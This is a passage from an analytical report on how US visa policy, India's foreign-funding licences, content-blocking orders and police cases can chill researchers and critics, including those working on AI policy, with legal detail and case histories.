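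A higher court might most readily disagree with Boasberg about how much to defer to the executive. Judges usually give the executive wide freedom to decide which foreigners may enter, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court used a lenient test to uphold a ban on travellers from several countries. Boasberg distinguished that ban from the new policy because the ban's text was neutral and it followed a worldwide review of security practices. He also emphasized that the new policy reached people already living in the United States, who have stronger constitutional rights. That reasoning protects Ahmed and Member A better than it would a fact-checker applying from Delhi who has never lived in the country.

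### The position in December 2026

The judge granted a stay, which suspends the policy while the lawsuit continues. He did not decide whether the government may exclude or deport any particular person. The immigration law firm Fragomen explained in *Federal District Court Temporarily Stays State Department Policy on Visa Applicants* (2026) that the stay protects everyone who works in the affected fields, including people outside the coalition.

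The stay does not cover the government's general review of applicants' social media, so officers may still read their posts. A researcher who posts about disinformation may find it hard to tell whether those posts or something else led to a visa refusal. Boasberg also declined to bar retaliation against the coalition's members for taking part in the lawsuit. He called their concern understandable but the proposed order too broad, and said they could return if a more concrete threat arose.

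In August the coalition asked for clarification of how far the stay extended, and the government opposed the request. On 4 November the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed that the stay covers a disputed passage known as "paragraph 8".

Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reports that the government asked the court in May to dismiss the whole case, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury. After the July ruling, Fragomen expected the State Department to appeal. The filings published by mid-November included no appeal, although the usual 60-day period had passed, so the stay appears to remain in force in early December. The government could still win the case or write a new, more narrowly worded policy.

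### From platform research to AI research

The court evidence concerns people who study social media and has little connection to AI. Ahmed's organisation has published an investigation of ChatGPT, but Rogers did not cite it when she explained why the government had acted against him. In the clearest example involving AI, a foreign scholar who already had funding asked to join the laboratory of J. Nathan Matias, the Cornell computer scientist, to work on AI, social media and young people's mental health. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Matias said no because he feared that the government would target the scholar.

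In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Technology Researchers Challenge Trump Policy Threatening Deportation for Work on Social Media*, Geurkink argues that the rapid spread of AI makes independent researchers more necessary than ever. That is a reason to care about losing AI researchers' criticism, but not evidence that they have stopped criticizing.

The wording of the December cable could nevertheless apply to some of them. AI companies have trust-and-safety teams that try to stop chatbots from helping with fraud or violence, and compliance staff who deal with laws such as the EU's AI Act. Read literally, the cable would have required an officer to seek a refusal for an H-1B applicant from either group. No such case has come to light in the lawsuit.

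The visa policy targets work on online content, not foreigners' criticism of US policy on AI chips. But the deportation power behind it covers anything the Secretary of State believes could seriously harm foreign policy, and chip exports are a central issue in US relations with China. In 2025 the government also used immigration law against foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech, and a federal court in Massachusetts concluded that officials had meant to frighten noncitizens into silence. AI researchers on visas therefore have some reason for caution, though nobody has collected sworn evidence from them like the evidence in the coalition's case.

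### How many AI researchers are noncitizens

A comparable threat to AI researchers could affect a larger share of the field. Roughly half of the coalition's members, or about 250, are in the United States, and only 30 to 40 of them (12% to 16%) are noncitizens. The noncitizen share among AI researchers in the country is almost certainly higher, although the best-known figures measure where people studied rather than their citizenship.

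MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, examined researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so nearly two-thirds had taken it abroad. The share who are noncitizens is probably lower, because many of them will have become citizens since, though some foreigners also took their first degree in the United States.

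Many future researchers also depend on visas. According to the National Science Foundation, people on temporary visas earn more than half of the computer science doctorates that US universities award. Most of them need a work visa to stay, and for many that means an H-1B.

### How a work visa adds to an employer's power

An H-1B visa is tied to a particular job. The employer applies for it, and the worker can change employers only when the new one files its own application. A worker who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another kind of visa or leave the country. If the worker has to leave, so do a spouse and children on dependent visas.

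The employer often also controls the route to permanent residence. An H-1B normally lasts no more than six years, but a worker whose employer has sponsored them for a green card can usually extend it while waiting. Applicants born in India or China may wait many years because of annual limits on green cards for each country. If a worker changes jobs early in the process, the new employer may have to repeat much of the paperwork.

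Suppose two researchers at an AI company both think a new model is unsafe to release. One is a citizen with a year's savings, who could resign, testify to legislators and look for work afterwards. The other has an H-1B visa, a spouse and two children at school. If this researcher resigned to speak out, the family would have about two months to find another sponsor, and an AI company's interviews and paperwork could take up most of that time. The visa can therefore influence the decision to speak out even if the company never mentions it.

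The H-1B visa also makes it difficult to become an independent critic. A citizen can live on savings or freelance work after leaving a company, but someone with an H-1B needs a sponsor, and a small nonprofit may lack the money or legal staff to sponsor them. Academics with H-1Bs can also depend on their employers, because universities can sponsor people outside the annual limit on new H-1B visas and most companies cannot. An academic who wants to move to a company may therefore have to wait for a place under the limit.

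Whistleblower law only partly offsets visa holders' dependence on their employers. California's SB 53 protects eligible staff at AI companies whatever their citizenship, but a worker who wins a retaliation case after a year may already have left the country. US law also forbids employers to punish H-1B workers for reporting abuses of the visa programme, but that protection would not cover a warning about a dangerous model.

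Junior researchers depend more on their employers than senior ones do. A famous researcher may receive several job offers within a week, and people with "extraordinary ability" can apply for a green card without an employer, an option junior researchers rarely have. Member A obtained permanent residence this way, partly because of expertise in content moderation, which later became a reason to fear deportation.

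The government is considering changes that would increase employers' power. The Department of Homeland Security has proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period, and the immigration service has proposed that its officers stop deferring to earlier approvals when deciding renewals. Without the grace period, an H-1B worker would need to find a new sponsor before doing anything that risked dismissal, and the search could make the current employer suspicious.

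## India's licences for foreign funding

Indian researchers who criticize their government may depend on a foreign grant that their institute needs a licence to receive. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), the Ministry of Home Affairs, which is also responsible for internal security, decides which Indian organisations may take money from abroad. In January 2024 the ministry cancelled the FCRA registration of the Centre for Policy Research (CPR), a leading think tank in Delhi, partly because of policy reports on CPR's website.

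### How the Act works

An organisation that has operated for at least three years can apply for registration, which it must renew every five years. An unregistered organisation can instead ask for "prior permission" to receive a fixed sum from a named donor for a particular project. All foreign money must first arrive at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, according to the Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026), the government's explanation of the law. Recipients may spend no more than 20% of this money on administration, and they file annual audited accounts that name their donors.

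Since 2020, recipients have also been unable to pass foreign money on to other organisations, even registered ones. The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that this cut off small groups that used to get foreign money through larger ones.

An organisation that loses its registration can't accept more foreign money. Its remaining foreign money and anything it bought with such money legally pass to a state government authority, but it can recover them if it registers again. In practice, the status of many of these assets has been unresolved because state governments said the law did not equip them to take possession.

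### The Centre for Policy Research

In September 2022 tax officials inspected CPR's premises in a "survey". The ministry suspended CPR's FCRA registration for 180 days in February 2023 and then extended the suspension, according to ThePrint's *‘Incomprehensible’, says Centre for Policy Research after govt cancels its FCRA licence*. In June the tax authorities also cancelled CPR's tax exemption.

About three-quarters of CPR's income came from abroad, according to press reports at the time. DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* reported that by October 2023 CPR had been unable to pay salaries for six months and at least 80 people had left. CPR's lawyer told a court that it was suffering because of "dissent". The ministry cancelled the registration on 10 January 2024.

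According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the ministry accused CPR of diverting foreign donations to "protests and legal battles against developmental projects" in order to harm India's economic interests. CPR denied the accusation. The political scientist Ajay Mehra, writing in The Wire, called the charge serious but asked how a research institute could stop protesters from using its findings.

The ministry also held that the Centre for Policy Research (CPR) had produced current affairs programmes, which the Act forbids recipients of foreign money to do. Asian Democracy Chronicles reported that the ministry based this on two publications, one giving an overview of a law on air quality and the other dealing with policy challenges for a new government. In its statement on the cancellation, CPR said that treating such reports as current affairs programming challenged "the very basis of the functioning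 of a research institution".

The current affairs charge is a greater threat to other researchers than the protest charge, because an institute can avoid paying for protests, but almost every policy institute publishes overviews of new laws.

The Delhi High Court suspended the cancellation of CPR's tax exemption, and the Supreme Court dismissed the tax department's appeal, according to the case note *PCIT v. Centre for Policy Research*. CPR says it also won interim relief from the High Court while its FCRA registration was suspended. *Centre for Policy Research v. Union of India* (Delhi High Court, 2023) concerned CPR's access to a quarter of its foreign funds.

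CPR's challenge to the cancellation itself has moved slowly. In March 2024 the Delhi High Court asked the government to respond to the appeal. Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea by think-tank against FCRA licence* reported that the government's lawyer "vehemently opposed" it. India Legal's *Delhi High Court issues notice to Centre on CPR challenging cancellation* gave the next hearing date as 25 April 2024. No ruling appears to have been reported since.

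Other organisations have won in court. In July 2025 the same court overturned the government's refusal to renew the Indian Social Action Forum's registration, because the government had given no reasons (Thapliyal 2025, *'One Line Email, Non Application Of Mind'*). Two months later the Supreme Court let stand an order to renew two other groups' registrations. EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society, called this kind of intervention rare.

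CPR still publishes research on subjects such as small towns and cross-border rivers. Its website lists four active research initiatives and eight inactive ones, including the Technology & Society Initiative. The site gives no reason why any of the eight stopped, and some of the researchers may have continued their work elsewhere.

### How many organisations have lost their registration

On 15 July 2026 the ministry's website listed 22,498 registrations as cancelled, 15,212 as expired and 14,449 as active, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026). About 28% of the total were therefore still active. In February 2024 Human Rights Watch had reported 20,697 cancellations, so the ministry cancelled about 1,800 more in the following two and a half years.

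The government says that many of these organisations lost their registration because they failed to file accounts or renew on time. Nearly 6,000 registrations ended on 1 January 2022, and an official told ThePrint that 5,789 of those organisations had not applied for renewal, while the ministry had refused 179. Those refused included Oxfam India, a prominent organisation. The total number of cancellations is a poor measure of how many critics the ministry has punished unless it is broken down by reason.

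### The rules in force since June 2026

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* took effect on 22 June without a vote in Parliament. Organisations used to register under one or more of five broad headings: religious, cultural, economic, educational and social. Now they must choose from 105 specific purposes under those headings and name the states where they will work. They need the ministry's approval to add a purpose or state later. Organisations already registered have until 21 June 2027 to submit their choices.

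The rules also require an organisation to spend at least 1 million rupees of foreign money over two years, or it may lose its registration. An institute could fall below that minimum if it raises most of its money in India and takes only a small foreign grant, even though this mix would make it less dependent on any single source.

Foreigners who are not of Indian origin can't ordinarily serve as "key functionaries" of a registered organisation. The term covers directors, trustees and anyone else who controls the organisation or is responsible for managing it. A junior researcher would not normally count as a key functionary, but the head of an AI programme might.

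Each year the organisation must list its social media accounts and everything that it or its key functionaries have published, with a short description of each item. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), an American group that advises charities, tells organisations in *India's FCRA Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that they must also disclose key functionaries' own social media accounts and posts, but the official text does not say this. It requires only the organisation's accounts, and its examples of publications are books, magazines and newspaper articles. However, it makes no exception for what a director writes in a private capacity, and organisations must name any website where an item appeared, so a personal blog could count.

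The ban on news is older than the rules, but a note on the new annual form words it more broadly. The Act refers to current affairs "programmes", while the note covers "any news or current affairs related matters" in any mass medium. ICNL and the Council on Foundations' *2026 Amendments to India's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (FCRA)* are even more cautious. Both say that organisations can still publish research but not "political commentary", a phrase that does not appear in the rules. An institute that follows this advice may withhold articles that the ministry would have allowed.

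A court might strike down parts of the rules. Under Indian law, ministries can make rules to carry out an Act but not to extend it. Sriram (2026), in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, argues that the closed list of purposes, the limits on where organisations may work and the new duties for key functionaries may all go beyond what Parliament authorized.

### An institute that audits a government AI system

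Suppose a research institute in Delhi uses a grant from a European foundation to test the software that a state government uses to decide who receives subsidized food. The institute finds that the software wrongly rejects 6% of eligible families.

The institute could register under the seventh educational purpose, "Research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs". Because the list includes this purpose, Human Rights Watch and seven other groups overstated the problem when they argued in a joint statement on the rules that the list effectively excludes policy research. An official could still decide that a particular audit was campaigning. The institute would also have to register for both Delhi and the state where it tests the software. It might not qualify at all if its chief scientist were a German with management duties.

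Publishing the results would be harder to plan. The table gives one interpretation of the Act and the new rules in light of CPR's case.

| What the institute publishes | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A technical report on the test and its error rates | Low | Research is a registered purpose |
| A private briefing for state officials | Low | It does not use a mass medium |
| A policy paper urging the state to suspend the software | Uncertain | The ministry treated two of CPR's policy reports as current affairs |
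| A video series on the software and the families it rejected | High | It resembles a current affairs programme |
| The director's newspaper column during a state election | High | It comments on the news, and the institute must declare it |

These answers could depend on when a report is published. A report on food software may look academic one month and like current affairs the next, if families have gone hungry and newspapers have reported it. The audit would then be most dangerous to publish when it was most useful to the public.

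Paying for the column with Indian donations wouldn't solve the institute's problem, because the Act bars certain kinds of organisation from receiving any foreign money. The institute's eligibility depends on whether it produces news, whoever pays for it. The safest course would be to publish the error rate and privately recommend to officials that the software be switched off, but then families who had lost their food wouldn't learn that experts had recommended this.

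### The pending amendment bill

The government introduced a separate bill in March 2026 to change the Act itself. It would create a "designated authority" to take over foreign-funded assets when an organisation's registration ends. An organisation that regained its registration within a set period would get all the assets back. Otherwise, the authority could transfer them to government departments or sell them. According to ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Bill, 2026*, the authority could take control without going to court, although the organisation could appeal to a district judge afterwards.

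For a technical institute, these assets could include the servers it runs its tests on. ICNL adds that the bill is unclear about property that foreign and Indian donors funded jointly. Key functionaries would be liable for the organisation's offences unless they could show they did not know about them. The bill would also cut the maximum prison sentence under the Act from five years to one.

Opposition parties and Catholic bishops attacked the bill (Narayan, *A Renewed Push for Stringent Funding Restrictions on NGOs*, 2026), and the government put it on hold. In August it went to a joint committee of both houses. Nair (2026) reports in *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session* that Christian groups have asked the committee to drop the bill, while organisations linked to the RSS, the Hindu nationalist movement from which the ruling party grew, want it strengthened. On 6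 December the law minister said the lower house would debate the bill once the committee had finished (The New Indian Express, *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report*, 2026).

### Sovereignty, transparency and control

The government argues that every state may regulate foreign money that could influence its politics, and that citizens can't judge such influence if it is hidden. It compares the FCRA with laws in the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada under which people acting for foreign interests must register. To show that the law doesn't ban foreign funding, it points out that about 16,200 organisations received some 230 billion rupees from abroad in 2024–25.

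This case is strong on disclosure. If a foreign foundation paid for the audit of the food software, Indian readers should know that. The new rules require organisations to name the original donor even when the money came through an intermediary. American technology companies also pay for policy work in India, and the same disclosure would help there.

But the comparison with other countries holds only for disclosure. Narayan notes that American organisations need no registration to receive foreign grants, and that the US law applies to agents of foreign principals. In its account of the Act, the Press Information Bureau says India's system follows the British principle that registration does not require advance approval of activities. Under the June rules, though, the ministry can "approve or reject" an organisation's request to add a purpose or a state. In its list of questions and answers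 from the same day, *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), the bureau acknowledges that the foreign laws differ in scope and design.

Officials have also defended the restrictions as a way to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that combats money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2024 the task force rated India partially compliant with its standard on nonprofits, because India restricts all foreign-funded groups rather than focusing on those at risk of financing terrorism.

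Critics also object that the Act leaves too much to officials' judgement. In 2016 a United Nations expert on freedom of assembly warned that the word "political" in the Act was broad enough to cover teaching people about their rights. In 2020 India's Supreme Court limited the word to active and party politics, in a case brought by the Indian Social Action Forum, which later had to sue over its licence renewal. That ruling should help an institute whose audit embarrasses a minister, since testing software is unlikely to count as party politics. It offers less protection against a charge of producing current affairs, the charge CPR faced.

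### Who pays for AI policy research instead

Mehra writes that Indian voluntary groups came to depend on foreign foundations because few Indian ones, apart from the Tata Trusts, would fund them. After the cancellation, he adds, CPR was left with only its grant from the Indian Council of Social Science Research, a government body. The government also funds research on safe AI through its IndiaAI Mission. An institute that replaced a foreign grant with money from either source would depend on the government whose systems it might want to criticize.

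Some groups that have criticized government AI systems manage on Indian donations. The Internet Freedom Foundation in Delhi, which tracks governments' use of facial recognition, raises its money from Indian donors. Indian philanthropists have supported the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which warned in a 2021 study that police use of facial recognition in Delhi would disproportionately affect Muslims. But there are few such donors, and several of the largest made their fortunes in technology.

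Technology companies are another source of funding. Google announced a $1 million grant in 2022 for a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Under a 2016 amendment to the FCRA, an Indian subsidiary of a foreign company generally doesn't count as a foreign source if its foreign ownership is within the legal limit for its industry. An American company's Indian subsidiary may therefore be able to fund an institute that has no FCRA licence, which a European foundation can't do.

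Company money has already reached debates on Indian technology policy. When the government proposed a law in 2024 to restrain the largest digital platforms, companies including Meta and Google funded and took part in an event about the bill, run by the technology policy publication MediaNama. *Big Tech Lobbying in India*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, notes that MediaNama's summary emphasized the dangers of over-regulation. SOMO also found that an American think tank had warned India against such a law in comments that did not disclose its funding from Amazon and Meta. A researcher told SOMO that companies cite this kind of work to support their own position.

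The government withdrew the bill in August 2025. SOMO attributes the withdrawal to the lobbying, but Indian companies had also objected, and the bill's critics may have believed what they said. The bill was about competition rather than AI, but the episode shows who can pay for events and reports while a technology law is under discussion. An institute with no foreign grants has fewer alternatives to that money.

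No AI policy group is publicly known to have lost its FCRA registration for criticizing AI policy. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch and its partners list nine organisations that they consider targets of the Act, and none works mainly on AI. CPR comes closest because it once had a technology programme, but neither of the ministry's reported grounds for acting against it concerned that programme. Such a list would not include an AI group that avoided criticism to keep its registration, and there is no sworn testimony from India about such self-censorship comparable to American researchers' testimony about the visa policy.

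## India's blocking orders and police cases against critics

The Indian government can act against one person's post, as well as affecting organisations through foreign-funding licences. In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international AI meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Workers from the youth wing of the opposition Congress party held a shirtless protest there, and some commentators accused them of embarrassing India. The journalist Anna Vetticad asked on X why a democratic protest should embarrass the country, and listed things she thought did, including violence against Muslims and Christians and the imprisonment of activists.

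Three days later, X emailed Vetticad to say that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had ordered the company to block the post in India (Vetticad, 2026, *A Protest, A Tweet, A Takedown*). Vetticad is a film critic, and her post was about politics, not AI. Her case shows how the government treated one of its critics during an AI summit, but it is not evidence that the government silenced a technical expert.

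### How a Section 69A order works

The ministry cited Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. That section lets the government block online content to protect India's sovereignty, defence, security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain crimes, but it does not list embarrassment to the country as a ground.

A blocking order normally begins with a request from a ministry or state government to a "designated officer", a senior official ranked joint secretary or higher. The officer is supposed to notify the person who posted the material or the platform that hosts it, and allow at least 48 hours for a reply. A committee of officials then decides whether the material meets one of the legal grounds for blocking. If the ministry's top civil servant approves, the officer orders the platform to block it. Platform staff who disobey can face up to seven years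 in prison.

In an emergency, the government can block first and consult the committee afterwards. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) reports that officials choose this route in most such cases, which means they don't have to give notice or hold a hearing beforehand.

Authors rarely hear from the government. The rules require notice to the "person or intermediary", but officials invariably notify only the intermediary, meaning the platform, according to *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* (2026) by SFLC.in, an Indian legal group that works on digital rights. Another rule makes blocking requests and orders confidential, so authors depend on what the platform decides to tell them. X told Vetticad which ministry and law were involved, which post had caused the order and how she could contest it, but not the legal ground for blocking the post.

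An author can ask the committee for a hearing or petition a High Court. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A partly because officials must record their reasons in writing, which allows people to challenge them. But an author who cannot see the reasons has little to argue against. The Karnataka High Court later ruled that notifying the platform was enough, and that confidentiality could justify withholding detailed reasons. In February 2025 SFLC.in asked the Supreme Court to strike down the confidentiality rule and to read "person or intermediary" as "person and intermediary". The court had not decided the case when the group wrote about the problem again in mid-2026.

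### The three-hour deadline

On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, the government gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. The new deadline took effect on 20 February, the summit's last day. Rediff's *More Ministries May Get Online Content Blocking Powers* (2026) explains that the deadline belongs to a procedure under Section 79(3)(b), separate from Section 69A of the same Act, though news reports often mention the two together.

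| | Section 69A order | Section 79(3)(b) notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | The IT ministry and the information and broadcasting ministry | Any ministry, regulator or police force, through an online portal called Sahyog |
| Minimum rank | Joint secretary | Joint secretary or equivalent; for police, deputy inspector general |
| Grounds | The short list in the Act | Any content the authority considers unlawful |
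| Time to comply | Set in the order | Three hours |
| If the platform refuses | Its staff can go to prison | It can lose its legal immunity for the post |

The government says speed is needed to stop deepfakes and other harmful material from spreading. In January 2026, people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make millions of sexualised images of women and children. Even Nikhil Pahwa, a digital rights activist who calls the new system "automated censorship", said the government had to act because platforms were behaving irresponsibly (Bukhari, 2026, *India's tougher AI social media rules spark censorship fears*).

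A three-hour deadline is better suited to removing fake nudes than to judging disputed technical claims. An engineer might post evidence that a state's welfare app exposes people's bank details, and the police might send the platform a notice calling the post false. A moderator could not reproduce the flaw in that time. Keeping the post could expose the platform to liability, while removing it would do it almost no harm, so the moderator would probably remove the post even if the engineer was right. Apar Gupta, head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, argued more generally that the time limit makes meaningful human review "structurally impossible at scale".

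SpicyIP's *Old Rule New Amnesia* (2026) notes press reports from March that the government was considering cutting the deadline to one hour. Rediff reported that the government also planned to let more ministries issue Section 69A orders.

### A critical report, and who has been blocked

Technical and legal criticism of India's AI policy did appear around the summit. Just before it opened, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, published a report on the harm AI could do to minorities in India.

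*AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, criticizes the Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025. The guidelines rely mostly on voluntary measures and existing statutes, and say India needs no separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". The report argues that these statutes are of little use to someone rejected by a hiring algorithm, because companies don't have to reveal how the algorithm works, or even that they used one. It also objects that the guidelines propose no independent oversight of the AI systems governments use for welfare and policing.

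No order to block the report has come to light. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026) covered it in detail for Indian readers. But in January 2024, two websites that the think tank's founder, Raqib Hameed Naik, ran to track hate speech in India became inaccessible there.

No engineer or AI researcher is publicly known to have had a post or account blocked under Section 69A for criticizing AI policy. SFLC.in's *Statement on Opaque and Arbitrary Takedowns of Online Speech* (2026) describes the people affected in early 2026 as journalists, commentators and operators of parody accounts. Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (August 2026) reports takedowns of posts by journalists, political parties and activists.

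Because the orders are secret, a blocked researcher who kept quiet would not appear in such accounts. But researchers have professional networks and access to journalists, so a series of blocks against well-known AI experts would probably have become public. The known cases better fit a government that objects to satire and political attacks than one that seeks out technical criticism.

Vetticad thinks the main purpose of such an order is to frighten the recipient, and others who hear about it, into censoring themselves. The one she received encouraged her instead. Few people see her posts, which she attributes to X's algorithm, and she took the order as a sign that her words still counted.

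### What the courts have restored

Several people have recovered their accounts by going to court. Prateek Sharma runs a parody account, "Dr Nimo Yadav", with about 1.36 million followers. On 19 March 2026, X told him that the IT ministry had ordered it to block the whole account in India. On 6 April, in *Prateek Sharma v. Union of India* (2026), the Delhi High Court ordered X to restore the account but keep the disputed posts blocked until the government's committee had heard him. By then the account had been offline for 18 days.

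Sharma had to prove his identity to the government and appear before the committee in person to be heard. This could deter an engineer at a state agency who anonymously criticized its software from asking for a hearing, because doing so would reveal the engineer's name. The order also left the ministry free to monitor Sharma's account and act again.

A week later, in *Sandeep Singh v. Union of India* (2026), the Delhi High Court gave a social worker a similar remedy and told the committee to show him which posts were objectionable. According to ThePrint's *HC order to restore 'Dr Nimo Yadav' X account* (2026), ministry officials said the earlier ruling validated their process because the posts they had objected to were still suspended.

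The remedy has not worked for everyone. On 21 May the government blocked the X account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a four-day-old satirical movement that already had more Instagram followers than the ruling party. The judge who had helped Sharma refused to restore the account for the time being, because the whole account appeared to be at issue rather than particular posts. He also declined to require that the blocking order be disclosed before the government had replied.

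Another account, "Nehr_Who?", was restored in April after a court order and blocked again on 27 July, this time on the orders of the information and broadcasting ministry. *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account* (Jha, 2026) reports the operator's claim that officials at a hearing questioned him about his political views and told him he was "masquerading as an Indian citizen". In September a different judge read the blocking order and asked why the government could not share it with the operator, since everything in it was already public. The government's lawyer maintained that it was confidential.

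Courts elsewhere have gone further on the other kinds of takedown. In August the Kerala High Court let a journalist resume using a Facebook account that police had got blocked. In October, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*, the Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled that authorities must send users a copy of any notice they send to a platform. The case concerned a news company's Facebook page. Police said one of the company's directors, who was accused of extortion, had used the page to intimidate the victim. The court found that the officer responsible was too junior to issue the notice. The ruling would help an engineer facing a police notice, but it does not remove the confidentiality rule for Section 69A orders.

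### Hari Prasad and the voting machine

The clearest Indian case of state action against a technical critic began much earlier, in 2010, when Hari Prasad, an engineer in Hyderabad, examined an Indian electronic voting machine with J. Alex Halderman, an American computer scientist, and Rop Gonggrijp, a Dutch security expert. The Election Commission had repeatedly called the machines tamperproof. The three found that someone with physical access could change the votes stored inside, or alter a machine long before an election so that it would steal votes later. They did not claim that anyone had done so in a real election.

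An anonymous source had given Prasad the voting machine. At 5:30 one Saturday morning in August, about ten police officers came to his home, asked where he had got it, then arrested him and drove him 14 hours to Mumbai. Halderman writes in Princeton CITP's *Indian E-Voting Researcher Remains in Police Custody* that the officers spoke of "pressure [from] the top" and promised to leave Prasad alone if he named the source. He refused, and the police charged him with theft and breaking into a government warehouse.

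The police did have something to investigate, since a machine was missing from a Mumbai warehouse and its number matched the one on the machine Prasad had demonstrated on television, according to Deccan Herald. Halderman replied that the police had offered no evidence that Prasad had entered the warehouse. He said the researchers believed their source had lawful access. DNA, a Mumbai newspaper, reported that the Election Commission defended the arrest.

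Prasad spent seven days in custody. The magistrate who granted bail said that even if the machine was stolen, Prasad appeared to have had no dishonest intention, because he was trying to show how such machines could be tampered with. In December the police tried to have his bail cancelled. According to the digital rights group EFF, he missed a conference talk on the research because the hearing was on the same day. The judge criticized the police for still not knowing who took the machine.

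An unproven theft accusation was enough to exclude Prasad from a technical discussion nine years later. In 2019 a regional party took him, by then its technical adviser, to a meeting with the Election Commission about the machines. The commission objected to him because of the theft case, although the party said the police had never filed a chargesheet, the document that sets out the case for trial (Scroll.in's *TDP defends including EVM theft-accused on delegation that met Election Commission*). The Hindu reported that the head of the commission had invited him to discuss the machines with its technical experts before learning of his background.

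In October 2010, less than two months after Prasad's arrest, a meeting of political parties agreed that voting machines should print a slip so voters could check their vote. Officials first used the slips in 2013 and had extended them to every constituency by the 2019 national election, according to the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi's *EVM VVPAT* (2024). That timeline does not mention Prasad, and opposition parties had also been demanding changes, so his share of the credit is uncertain.

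### Leaks of Aadhaar data

Two later cases concerned Aadhaar, the national identity system that gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and eye scans. In May 2017 Amber Sinha and Srinivas Kodali of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, reported that four government websites had exposed up to 135 million Aadhaar numbers, many of them alongside bank details. The agency that runs Aadhaar wrote to the group suggesting that someone must have hacked one of the sites, and demanded the names of those involved. The researchers said the data had been open to the public. No prosecution is known to have followed.

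In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter at *The Tribune*, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees, about $8, for a login that revealed the name, address and other details of anyone whose Aadhaar number she entered. The agency that runs Aadhaar denied that its biometric data had been breached and complained to the police, who opened a case that named Khaira. After journalists protested, the minister responsible said the government respected press freedom and that the case was against unknown persons. Within a week of Khaira's article, the agency announced temporary "virtual" numbers that people could use in place of their Aadhaar numbers. There is no public record that Khaira was tried.

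Neither Khaira nor Prasad is known to have been convicted, but the investigations were a burden in themselves, and the authorities in all three cases focused on how the critics had obtained access. This focus is particularly dangerous for technical experts because, unlike columnists, engineers have to test a voting machine to criticize it, and Indian law has no general exemption for good-faith security research. Someone who tested a government's facial recognition system without permission could face similar questions. The summit report by the two civil society groups recommended legal protection for researchers, which would address this problem more directly than any change to Section 69A.

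### Conduct rules at public universities

Many of India's leading AI researchers work at publicly funded institutions, where employment rules can restrict what they say. The conduct rules for India's central civil servants forbid them to criticize current or recent government policy in public. Governments have a reason for such rules, because officials must carry out even the policies they dislike. That reason is much weaker for professors, whose job includes judging whether policies work.

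It is disputed whether the rules for civil servants cover professors. Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi accused Ayesha Kidwai, a linguist, of breaking them by joining a protest against its vice-chancellor. Kidwai told Times Higher Education that the rules do not apply to academics, and took the matter to court. An AI researcher at a public university has to decide whether to publish a critical opinion piece without knowing whether the rules apply.

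Pressure can also be informal. Two academics told Times Higher Education that university officials had called them to meetings after they publicly criticized government policy. One said the conversation was civil but the "intent to intimidate" was clear, and that they now think twice before doing anything that might look like criticism of the government. The other said many younger colleagues had almost stopped signing public statements. Both spoke anonymously to protect their jobs, and the magazine could not verify their accounts. The accounts are consistent with India's low academic freedom score, but the magazine did not identify either academic as an AI researcher.

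In 2023 Sabyasachi Das, an economist at Ashoka University near Delhi, circulated a paper that found irregular patterns in close contests in the 2019 election and suggested that the ruling party had manipulated some of them. Ruling-party politicians attacked the paper, and the university publicly distanced itself from it. Das resigned, and officers from India's domestic intelligence agency then visited the campus to ask about the research. Ashoka is a private university, so civil-service rules did not cause his resignation.

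### Open debate on AI policy

India's AI rules have also changed in response to criticism. In October 2025 the government published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content and invited comments. Critics objected that the definition of such content was so broad it could cover ordinary photo editing. The final version was narrower and exempted educational and research material, though it had no explicit exemption for journalism or satire. But the consultation did not cover the three-hour deadline for removing content, which appeared only in the final rules, according to Telecom Live's *Social media firms must remove 'unlawful, hurtful' content within three hours*.

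In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* (2026), Constantino Xavier, a researcher at a Delhi think tank, calls India's technology policy as a whole "distinctly pluralistic" and much closer to that of other democracies than to China's. Xavier points to the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right, which constrained Aadhaar, and to the 2023 data protection law, which took nearly six years of consultation and parliamentary debate. Companies, civil society groups and opposition parties all forced changes to earlier drafts of the law.

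Xavier also acknowledges that the government is tempted to overreach, most visibly in India's frequent internet shutdowns. A ministry can consult organisations about a law and still block an individual's post. The Internet Freedom Foundation has experience of both. It criticizes AI policy under its own name, and its head, Gupta, also appeared in court for Sharma and the operator of "Nehr_Who?".

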